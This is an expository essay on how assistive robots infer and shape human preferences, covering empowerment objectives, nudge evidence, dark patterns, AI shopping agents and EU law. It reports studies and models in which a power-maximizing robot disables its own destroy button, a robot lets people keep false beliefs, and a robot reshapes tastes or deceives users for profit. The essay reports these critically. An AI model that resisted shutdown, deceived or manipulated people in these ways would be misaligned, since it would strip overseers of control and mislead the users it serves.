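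Suppose the robot proposes changing d of Ana's meals for the week, and each change is worth 1 point to her, so ΔV = d. With g(d) = d², judging three changes is nine times as hard as judging one. If ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Meals changed (d) | Gain | Penalty for difficulty | Chance she accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
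| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column shows the Fisher information, which measures how well her answer distinguishes between similar values of ρ. In this model it equals κ²g(d)² × P(accept) × P(reject). Her answer to a small proposal reveals little because the proposal is easy to judge whatever ρ is, and her answer to a very large one reveals little because she would almost certainly reject it. The most informative proposal changes about three meals, even though she is more likely to reject than accept a proposal that changes more than two. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one the person is more likely to reject than accept.

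An assistant that aims only for acceptance would therefore keep suggesting one change at a time and learn almost nothing about how much Ana can handle. But in the model, a rejected proposal does no harm beyond using up a turn. A real person might tire of reading plans she is likely to refuse, or stop trusting the robot that keeps making them.

A refusal is also ambiguous. Ana would reject the three-meal plan 82% of the time if it were worth 3 points to her but hard to judge, and just as often if it were easy to judge but left her 1.5 points worse off. The robot could separate these explanations by proposing a single meal from the plan, which she would accept 62% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second. This works only if the robot is right about how difficulty grows with distance, which it also has to assume.

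The researchers tested their planner, which looks two proposals ahead, in two simulated tasks with 200 runs each. In the first, the user started in a corridor that split into four branches and wanted to reach the end of one branch. The assistant could make five proposals. When distant proposals were hard to judge, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that also learned about the user but considered only the next proposal. An assistant that ignored this difficulty never succeeded, and one that knew everything about the user succeeded in 99% of runs. When proposals were easier to judge, the planner had no advantage.

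The second task allowed two proposals, and the planner used the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred. It reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a version that planned equally far ahead but did not account for what it would learn from the first answer. The average value of the result rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because both goals were good. Both tasks used only simulated users, which followed the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them.

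### People who are still finding out what they like

Most methods of inferring preferences assume that people already know what they like. Suppose Ana enjoys her usual soup half the time and would enjoy a new one 80% of the time. Her first bowl of the new soup has a 20% chance of disappointing her. If it does, and she goes by her experience so far, she will never order it again, and a robot designed on the assumption that she knows her tastes will infer that she dislikes it.

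*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with a standard model of learning by trial. The model is named after slot machines, which people used to call one-armed bandits. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and she finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees what she asks for but not how much she enjoys it.

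If the person knows her tastes and occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the robot can serve whatever she asks for most often. If she is still learning, this rule can make an early mistake permanent, as it would with the soup. Chan and colleagues prove that a different rule works if she asks most often for the option that has been best so far. The robot usually serves her most frequent request, but it also serves every option again at longer and longer intervals. Eventually she almost always gets what she likes best.

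They also trained assistants in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each worth 1 point or nothing. One simulated learner usually asked for the option that had been best so far and occasionally tried one at random. An assistant with the correct model of this learner raised its score by 2.1 points compared with no help. An assistant that assumed the learner knew its own tastes but made random slips lowered the score by almost 4 points. This assumption did more harm than good for four of the five learning strategies the researchers tried.

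A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. One simple strategy is to ask for the same thing again after a good experience and switch at random after a bad one. A person using it alone does badly because she abandons a good option after a single disappointment. But a robot can infer from each request whether she liked the last option, so it can do the learning for her. With the robot's help, this strategy came within 3.5 points of always having the best option, almost as close as the best unaided strategy, which came within 3.2.

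These results come from theory and simulations, and Chan and colleagues say future work should use more realistic models of how people learn. For Ana, the results suggest that the robot should occasionally offer a taste of something she has given up on. In the basic model, the robot would do this by overriding her request, but a household robot could instead put a spoonful beside her usual bowl.

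### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these methods assume that the person has a settled set of values, or will have one when she has finished learning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this assumption. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained what mental processes would make such an agent rational.

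In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose between the mug and an amount of money, typically valued it at $3.12. Being told that they owned the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if his reasoning does not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he still has to take something, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking the one in front. In that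 case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit that a helper could discover.

If this is right, the ΔV in the acceptance formula may have no fixed value for some pairs of options. A robot could still estimate ΔV by fitting the formula to Ana's choices, but the estimate would partly reflect how the robot had arranged the counter.

The objection does not apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake, because prices can be ranked objectively and nobody doubts that customers want the lower one. Ana's robot could safely correct her if she bought the same soup at the more expensive of two shops. Choosing between salt and taste is more like choosing between cake and fruit, where there is no objective ranking.

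Defenders of the approach deny that they need an inner rational agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), replying to the philosopher Daniel Hausman in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A helper can then look for a coherent set of preferences that suits Ana's attitudes without supposing that part of her mind has already worked it out. This avoids assuming an implausible inner agent, but more than one coherent set may suit her equally well, just as a student could consistently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12.

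The critics themselves don't object to an adviser who turns a client's inconsistent choices into a usable model, as long as the adviser doesn't claim to have discovered what the client really wants. This seems a good rule for robots too. If Ana's choices between two foods change with their position, the robot should record that she has no settled preference between them and ask how she wants them arranged.

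### When help changes what people want

A robot's help can also change the tastes it is trying to serve. Suppose Ana now values salty soup at 8 points and low-salt soup at 5. After two months of low-salt soup, she finds the salty kind unpleasant and values it at 5 and the low-salt kind at 7. Switching to low-salt soup loses 3 points a bowl by her present tastes but gains 2 by her later ones. Ana has made no mistake at either time, so the robot could not determine which figures to use even with a perfect method of separating values from errors.

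Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built this kind of influence into a robot's planning. They describe what a person currently believes or wants by a set of numbers, θ, which changes with experience:

θ(next) = f(θ at the start, everything she has seen and done since)

The robot learns f from recordings of people learning, then chooses actions that change θ in ways that increase the robot's own reward. In simulations, θ could stand for the person's understanding of how a robot moves, her preferences about a task, or her goal. In a study with real people, a robot arm used the method to help them learn to control it.

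In that study there was a right answer, because the arm moves in a certain way and the participants' beliefs about it could become more accurate, but there may be no right answer about how much Ana should like salt. If her robot scores itself by how well it satisfies whatever tastes she ends up with, it can improve its score by making her easy to please. For example, it might serve her the crackers that are always in stock until she no longer wants anything else.

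One remedy is to judge each change by the tastes she had before it. But this would also prevent the robot from helping her discover that she likes lentils. Her choices alone do not show whether she discovered a taste or acquired one, since in both cases she refused lentils in March and asks for them in May. The timing may offer a clue. Discovering a taste should take only a few bowls, while a taste acquired through habit should grow with repetition and may fade once the robot stops serving the dish.

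The robot could also ask beforehand which changes Ana would welcome. She may be glad to lose her taste for salt but not her taste for her mother's cooking. Her answer may depend on how the robot asks, but asking at least gives her a say before the change has shaped her opinion of it.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers would avoid the problem by having the assistant protect a person's power to reach many possible goals, whatever she wants. An early approach used a measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. It is high if different actions reliably lead to different results. Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that because empowerment is hard to compute, Du and colleagues (2020) used a substitute in their work on assistance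 via empowerment. They measured how widely the final results vary if the person acts at random.

Variety is a rough guide to power, since a person may be able to produce many results without being able to get the one she wants. Heitzig and Potham therefore measure power by goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of conditions that they think any measure of power should meet:

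power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals g that a person might have. C(g) is the probability that she would reach g if she wanted it, reduced somewhat if she would have to wait. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

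The 2025 work trained a robot on this objective in a small simulated building, where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### The best menu for someone who makes mistakes

The objective also gives an answer to how many options a robot should offer. Suppose Ana wants one of the k dishes on the counter, but sometimes picks a different one by mistake. The probability that she gets the dish she wants is:

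q = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

A higher β means that she chooses more accurately. Each of the k dishes is a possible goal, so the robot should make k × q^ζ as large as possible. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives:

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If e^β is 9 and ζ is 2, the best menu has 8 dishes.

| Dishes on the counter (k) | Chance she gets the one she wants (q) | k × q² | Power in bits |
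|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 2.53 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 45% | 2.43 | 1.28 |

With the best menu, Ana gets the wrong dish 44% of the time. A more accurate chooser does no better, because the robot offers her more dishes until her chance of getting the right one falls almost to half. This may be reasonable if the robot's goal is to keep many possibilities open, but few people would call it helpful.

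The answer also depends heavily on ζ. If ζ were 1, k × q would increase with every added dish, so the robot should put out every dish it has. The case for a shorter menu therefore depends on how much extra weight reliability deserves. That is a value judgement, although Heitzig and Potham give formal reasons for setting ζ to 2.

They suggest a compromise in which the robot learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight in the sum, though this means it is guessing the person's goals again. Suppose there are 12 dishes, and the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that Ana wants one of four favourites, each equally likely, and a 10% chance that she wants one of the other eight, also equally likely. The best menu is then the four favourites. With that menu, she gets what she wants 75% of the time if it is one of the favourites, and never if it is another dish, unless she asks for it.

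Even the version that ignores Ana's actual goals needs to know β. If e^β were 5 instead of 9, the best menu would have 4 dishes. To estimate β from Ana's choices, the robot has to know which of them were mistakes, which requires knowing what she wanted. The designer also has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If the robot counts each brand of cracker as a goal, twelve brands could give her as much power as twelve different meals.

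### What a power-protecting robot might do

Some of the predicted behaviour is welcome. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot can decide how many times to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. If it obeys at once, the person gets what she wants about 89% of the time, after a small deduction for waiting. Asking once raises this to 96%. The added delay and chances of a slip from asking a second time outweigh the benefit.

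The objective also protects people with few options. If two people each start with only one choice between two options, then under one natural setting, no increase in one person's power, however large, could justify the robot taking away the other's choice. If Ana shared the robot with her daughter, it could not make her daughter's life easier by taking away the little that Ana can still decide.

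Other predictions are worrying. In a model where a person can pause or destroy the robot, the robot usually disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce what the person can achieve. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the person to use the buttons too often or its help makes too much difference to them. So the people who depend on the robot most would be the least able to switch it off, even temporarily.

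The robot might also encourage people to believe false things about each other. Suppose Ana and her flatmate would each let the kitchen become unusable unless they thought the other would respond by no longer sharing food, which neither would really do. If the robot lets both believe it, the kitchen stays clean and both can cook whatever they like, which increases their power as the formula measures it. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the robot expects others to do. This would discourage the deception, but it amounts to adding honesty as a separate aim rather than deriving it from concern for power.

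They also expect the robot to withhold the means of self-harm from someone it thinks would use them, since an injury would reduce her power later. Withholding them may often be right, but it means the robot can still overrule people for their own good without having any view about what is good for them. A robot that does research for someone could also gain more power than she does, if it can understand the findings and she can't.

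Nobody has tested these predictions beyond the locked door and a few small models. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent critics to look for flaws. For now, the objective seems more useful as a check on another objective than as a replacement for it. For instance, a robot that infers Ana wants less salt could act on that inference but make no change that would sharply reduce her ability to get something else.

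### How to check an inferred value

To test whether a robot has understood what people want, researchers could begin with tasks where the goal is known. They could pay participants to find the packet with the least salt, first with labels in small type and then in large type. This would show how hard each person finds reading the labels and how often they make mistakes, without assuming anything about their tastes in food.

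The robot would then watch their ordinary choices for a few weeks and state its conclusions with a probability, such as an 80% chance that this person would sacrifice some taste to eat less salt. Researchers would compare these conclusions with goals that participants had written down beforehand and the robot had not seen. They would also check how well it predicted choices in rearranged kitchens. Good predictions would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the robot knew what people wanted, since Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account predicts behaviour just as well as the realistic one.

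Participants would also hear the robot's conclusion and its evidence, then say whether they accepted the conclusion. Because people may agree with anything plausible that a machine tells them about themselves, a randomly chosen group should hear the opposite conclusion, argued equally well, and learn the truth afterwards. If this group accepted the opposite conclusion as often as the others accepted the real one, participants' agreement would not be evidence that the robot was right.

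The researchers would ask the same questions again a week later, in a different order and before lunch instead of after it. If a person's answers changed, the robot should have reported that she had no settled preference. Another group would live with robots that watched but never helped, to show how much people's tastes change without assistance. The robot would deserve some trust if the conclusions to which it assigned 80% probability matched people's written goals about 80% of the time, and if people accepted its real conclusions much more often than the reversed ones. It should still ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

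## Results in the field, commercial use and legal limits

A robot that knew exactly what Ana wanted would still be of little use if rearranging her kitchen hardly changed what she ate. Nobody has measured the effect of such changes by robots in real homes. The closest evidence comes from nudges that governments, employers and researchers have tried on the public, and experts disagree about how to interpret it.

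### How much nudges change behaviour

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who is nudged does better than about 67% of people who are not.

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so published effects tend to be larger than the true ones. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of this bias. They ran it on all the results, and again on only the most precise result from each study.

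| Average effect (d) | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure, such as defaults and effort | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nudges about food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Nudges about money | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The title of their paper is easy to misread, because the corrected data fit a small average effect for nudges overall about as well as they fit none, and the most precise results slightly favour an effect. There is clear evidence against an average effect only for some groups of nudges, including those involving information, assistance or money.

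Designers of Ana's robot can defend clear labels more easily than its other tools on grounds of autonomy, but labels belong to the group with the weakest results. Defaults and physical layout look more promising but are harder to defend. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a similar pattern in research on healthy eating, where making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels. But the labels in these studies were mostly the same for everyone, so the results provide little evidence about a robot that calculates which facts a particular person needs.

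An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes Maier and colleagues on this point, along with Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), whose corrected average was −0.01. Both teams assumed that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a bell curve centred near zero fits only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well, and hardly any backfired.

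Replication Index calculates, using the bell curve from Maier and colleagues' method, that nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. On the same curve, about 45% of nudges have the opposite of their intended effect, so the 0.26 average is encouraging only for someone who can pick the working nudges in advance. A robot could try an arrangement and drop it if it backfired, but it would need many evenings of data to tell a small effect from chance.

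### Why government trials find less

A nudge unit is a government team that designs and tests nudges. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two of the largest American units, involving 23 million people. Because the record includes unpublished trials, selective publication could not distort the average. The units' nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8%. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33% in relative terms.

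DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Suppose 20% of people normally sign up for something, and a researcher tests a nudge on two groups of 250. The groups must differ by about 7 points for the result to be statistically significant. If the nudge adds 1.4 points, the trial will reach significance only when chance makes the effect look about five times its true size, and journals publish those trials. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. The comparison left out defaults, so 1.4 points may understate what a robot could achieve using them.

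Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, found two further reasons in 123 trials. Nudges work better on people who already have some wish to act, and effects look larger when researchers measure the outcome narrowly. Text reminders from a Californian hospital system raised the COVID-19 vaccination rate at its own sites by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. When the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in the state, the effect was 1.0 point, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reminders had mostly changed where and when people got a vaccination they were going to get anyway.

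A household robot could easily make the same mistake. If it counts only the biscuits taken from the cupboard, it will record a success when Ana starts buying biscuits at the station instead.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, object to the 8.7-point average altogether. They argue that such averages often combine results nobody can sensibly compare and include studies that do not properly test the question. Their objection seems right for a designer choosing between two particular arrangements. The averages are still useful as a warning that a robot company's first small trial will probably overestimate the effect.

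### What automatic enrolment adds to savings

Automatic enrolment in pension plans is the standard example of a nudge that works. It raised participation from 49% to 86%, as described earlier, but that rise doesn't show how much more people end up saving. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

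Calculated in the traditional way, from contributions in the first year, the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. Over the long run the figure was 0.6%, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. The researchers give four reasons:

- people without automatic enrolment raised their own contributions later and partly caught up;
- only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase in a wider sample of firms, and 29% accepted the third;
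- many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions;
- people withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts when they changed jobs.

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, also finds that the gains shrink between the first and third years, although automatic enrolment makes savings more equal. His model fits the data if changing a pension contribution takes time and trouble worth about $250. By that estimate, a good default can be worth up to $250 to someone who would otherwise have enrolled herself, even if she saves the same amount. This benefit would not appear in a study of bank balances alone. Laibson told the trade publication PLANSPONSOR that the automatic features help workers on balance, even though they don't build wealth in the long run.

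Effects often fade in other settings too. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled studies of environmental nudges and found significant effects up to 60 days afterwards, but results varied more after that.

### Effects on other tasks

Measuring only the behaviour a nudge targets can also underestimate its benefits. In the two-task experiment by Altmann and colleagues, participants had 60 seconds to divide between a memory game and a maths task with a pre-selected answer. Simplifying the maths improved their choices in that task by 21%, and making the default more reliable improved them by 18%. Each change also raised performance in the unchanged memory game by 22%.

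Mental capacity affected who gained from the help and on which task. The maths accounted for 85% to 89% of the extra earnings in the quarter of people with the least capacity, but only 3% in the quarter with the most, who had already been getting the sums right and used the time they saved on the game. An evaluation of the maths alone would have missed nearly all of the second group's gain.

Other nudges take up people's attention. Altmann and colleagues cite research in which reminders led people to neglect things the reminders did not mention. If Ana's robot chimes whenever she reaches for the salt, she may eat less salt but forget to call her sister. Quietly putting low-salt soup within reach doesn't distract her, but it makes her less likely to notice what the robot is doing.

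### When changed behaviour is no benefit

The largest effect in Mertens and colleagues' data, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served larger portions. According to Replication Index, the figure is inflated because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, and a fairer measure would be about 0.8. At either size, the result counts in the data as a nudge that worked, though few people would say that it helped the customers.

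Suppose robots in 100 homes make low-salt soup the default, and 30 people switch to it. Of these, 18 wanted less salt and gain 3 points each, while 12 like salt and lose 4 points each because they never get around to objecting. The net gain is 54 − 48 = 6 points. If only 15 of the 30 had wanted less salt, there would have been a net loss of 15 points. A researcher who measured only which soup people ate would report the same 30-percentage-point effect in both cases, far larger than nudge units typically find.

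*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted what it favours. This fits Saccardo and colleagues' finding about motivation and suggests that nudges mostly help people do what they already meant to do. But the people who respond are not all alike, and the 12 who lose can be identified only by asking them.

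### Choice engines and personalized nudges

If the same nudge helps one person and harms another, an obvious remedy is to give them different nudges. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, proposes AI "choice engines" that tailor help to each consumer. He argues that they could preserve autonomy while making up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. They might also take account of harm to others. Because people care about different things, he wants them to remain largely free to choose.

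A $500 fridge that uses $90 of electricity a year costs $1,400 over ten years, while a $700 fridge that uses $50 a year costs $1,200, so a shopper who chooses by price tag alone loses $200. But someone who will leave her fridge behind in three years would pay $770 for the first and $850 for the second, so an engine that always recommended the efficient model would be wrong for her. An engine with information about her plans can show her the figures that apply to her, and she can still buy either fridge.

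Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* acknowledges that Sunstein warns of manipulation and self-interested designers, but sees the greatest danger in choice engines that work well. The traditional liberal argument for freedom of choice is that people know their own interests best. If a machine can identify those interests more accurately, that argument no longer protects people's choices from it. People who value autonomy for its own sake can still defend freedom of choice on that ground, but Sunstein's critics are right that the option to refuse means less when hardly anyone uses it.

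There is still little evidence that personalizing a nudge improves it. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine*, a review of health apps and similar tools, found that their nudges were generally not tailored to individual profiles. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested product recommendations that a large language model (LLM) explained separately for each user and item. Framing and references to what other people buy still influenced choices in these generated explanations. The paper suggests that personalization may explain why the effect was robust, since each explanation concerned a product that already suited the user. That is plausible, but people already inclined towards a product may need little persuading.

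Two field trials are better designed to test whether AI adds anything to an ordinary nudge. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a five-week trial with 233 university residents in Beijing. An AI agent wrote nudges about electricity and hot water from each person's profile and past responses, while the comparison groups got conventional feedback. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a 60-day trial with four groups. One group got no nudges. The other three got nudges from the same library, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a program that learned from each person's responses.

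The random group is especially valuable because if the learning program beat only the group without nudges, the messages themselves might explain the result, rather than the personalization. However, neither hot water use nor exercise directly measures how well someone's life is going, and the person who takes a shorter shower is not the main beneficiary.

### Who sets the objective

A program that can find the best arrangement for Ana can also find the best one for the company that built it if only its objective is changed. Suppose the robot scores each of three arrangements by (1 − w) × Ana's benefit + w × the company's profit, where w is the weight the company gives to its own profit.

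| Arrangement | Ana's benefit | Maker's profit | When the robot picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labels on everything | 7 | 1 | w below 0.4 |
| The maker's soup as the default | 5 | 4 | w between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| The maker's crisps beside the kettle | 2 | 6 | w above 0.6 |

If Ana would get 3 points without a robot, she is still better off with one that gives the company's interests the same weight as hers, and she would probably recommend it to friends. A satisfaction survey, or a trial comparing the robot with no robot, would show that it helps people but not that it withheld 2 points from Ana. A robot that exploits its owner this way is harder to detect than one that makes its owner worse off.

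Companies already shape the environments in which their customers decide. Designers call an interface a dark pattern when it tricks or pressures users into something that harms them, such as a cookie banner that makes tracking easy to accept and tedious to refuse. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

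In *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions*, Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues (2024) drew on discussions with 15 experts in psychology and dark patterns to map how dark patterns exploit the biases that nudges rely on. The study reports expert judgement and did not measure harm. It also describes "bright patterns", which use the same techniques to protect privacy. These seem to improve people's decisions but steer them just as much, so the technique alone does not show whose interests a designer is serving.

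Search tools can also favour the companies that make them. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service prominently in search results and moving rivals further down, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google's users could still scroll down to the rival services, just as Ana can reach past the crisps.

The effects of harmful defaults may also last longer than those of helpful ones. In *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025), groups of four took tokens from a shared pool. Each player earned x × (2.3 − 0.025X), where x is the number of tokens the player took and X is the group's total. If everyone takes 11 tokens, each earns 13.2. If everyone takes 23, nobody earns anything, but someone who takes 23 while the others take 11 earns 20.7. People took more with a default of 23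 than with no default, and less with a default of 11. Both effects wore off, but the effect of the 11-token default wore off sooner. Cooperative players were among those who took more because of the default of 23.

A company can do all of this without changing anyone's mind. Ana can take the crisps beside the kettle and still believe just as firmly that she should eat less salt.

### AI agents that choose for people

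Ana might avoid the supermarket's tricks by having her assistant do the shopping, but shops would then try to influence the assistant instead. Cherep and colleagues tested fourteen AI models on the prize-basket games described earlier. People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and several other models took it every time. Many models also followed random suggestions much more often than people did.

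Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults or suggestions. When given more computing time to reason, they became less likely to accept the default but cost more to run. With defaults on offer, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points, about the same as people, because the default was usually a decent basket. So a company that tested its shopping agent only on earnings would not learn that the agent accepts whatever a shop pre-selects.

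The gap was wider in a simulated online shop. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 models to choose between pairs of products. Labels such as "best seller" changed people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, and product order changed it by 4. Among the models, the largest effect of prices, ratings, order or labels exceeded 90 points. An agent with no other instructions might reasonably buy the cheaper of two similar products every time, but choosing a product because it came first is harder to justify.

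Agents remain susceptible to nudges even when they reason more. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested 3,600 agents built on six more recent models in a simulated grocery shop. With extensive reasoning, the agents were less influenced by defaults but more influenced by signs of what other shoppers had chosen. The first change occurred mostly in the providers' larger models and the second mostly in their smaller ones. Exact figures from such tests date quickly as companies release new models.

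Even if an agent is no easier to sway than a person, using the same agent in many households creates a new risk. People fall for different tricks, so a shop that misleads some customers will fail with others. But if a million households use the same model, a seller who finds one label that sways it can influence all of them. An assistant could protect Ana by ignoring labels she has not said she cares about and by checking whether it would choose the same soup if the shop listed the products in a different order.

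### What European law forbids

Suppose Ana lives in the European Union and can choose between two robots. The helpful one makes every label easier to read, serves a default she chose, and undoes any change on request. The exploitative one has learned that she is easier to persuade when she has slept badly. On those evenings it puts crisps sold by its maker beside the kettle and falsely tells her that the soup has run out. It also adds more crisps to her weekly order unless she objects.

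Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

- the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- she takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
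- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, which may build up over time, but it does not require deception. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

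The lie about the soup is plainly deceptive, so whether it is legal depends on the harm it causes. If Ana is healthy and spends an extra €3 a week on crisps, she loses about €156 a year, which a court might not consider significant. If she has heart failure, the salt could put her in hospital. The same trick may therefore be legal with one user and illegal with another. Tiredness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although the exploitative robot depends on it, and a resource-rational model of Ana describes this kind of limited attention.

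Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has a lower threshold because it does not require significant harm. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it would usually not cover the robot itself. If the robot's maker ran an online marketplace, the article could apply to parts of its website. It exempts small firms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

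Older consumer law fills part of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from misleading consumers or unfairly distorting their economic behaviour. Courts judge most practices by their effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's highest court accepted that such a consumer may have cognitive biases that impair her decisions. This brings the law closer to Simon's picture of the decision-maker, but a test based on the average consumer is poorly suited to a robot that tailors its tactics to one person.

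| What the robot does | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Makes every label easier to read | Lawful |
| Serves a default that Ana chose | Lawful |
| Says falsely that the soup has run out | Misleading under consumer law if it leads her to buy something; also banned by Article 5 if significant harm is likely |
| Adds crisps to the order unless she objects | She can probably reclaim the money, because traders need express consent for extra payments |
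| Puts the maker's crisps beside the kettle when she is tired | Unclear |

The last row is the most troubling because nobody lies to Ana and she can ignore the crisps. A program that searches for profitable arrangements will find many like this one, each too small to take to court.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act may address some of these cases. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on subjects including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before the act becomes binding, so a company selling a robot in December 2026 has to comply only with the existing rules. The act could usefully require companies to tell users whether an assistant's objective gives any weight to sales, wherever the assistant operates. Regulators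 could check this by inspecting the objective in the software, without having to prove that a particular action, such as putting out a bowl of crisps, caused harm.

### A field trial of benefit

To test whether such assistants benefit people, researchers could give similar robots to households for a year and randomly assign each household to one of four groups. The first group's robots would only fetch and carry. The second group's robots would also give plain recommendations. The third group's robots would follow a few fixed rules, such as putting the foods a person says she wants to eat more of within easy reach. The fourth group's robots would calculate an arrangement for each person and keep adjusting it.

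The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each group needs roughly 15.7/d² households, which is about 85 for the published average of 0.43 and about 1,300 for the corrected figure of 0.11. A company that planned its trial around the published average would probably miss a real benefit, or would find one only by luck and overestimate its size.

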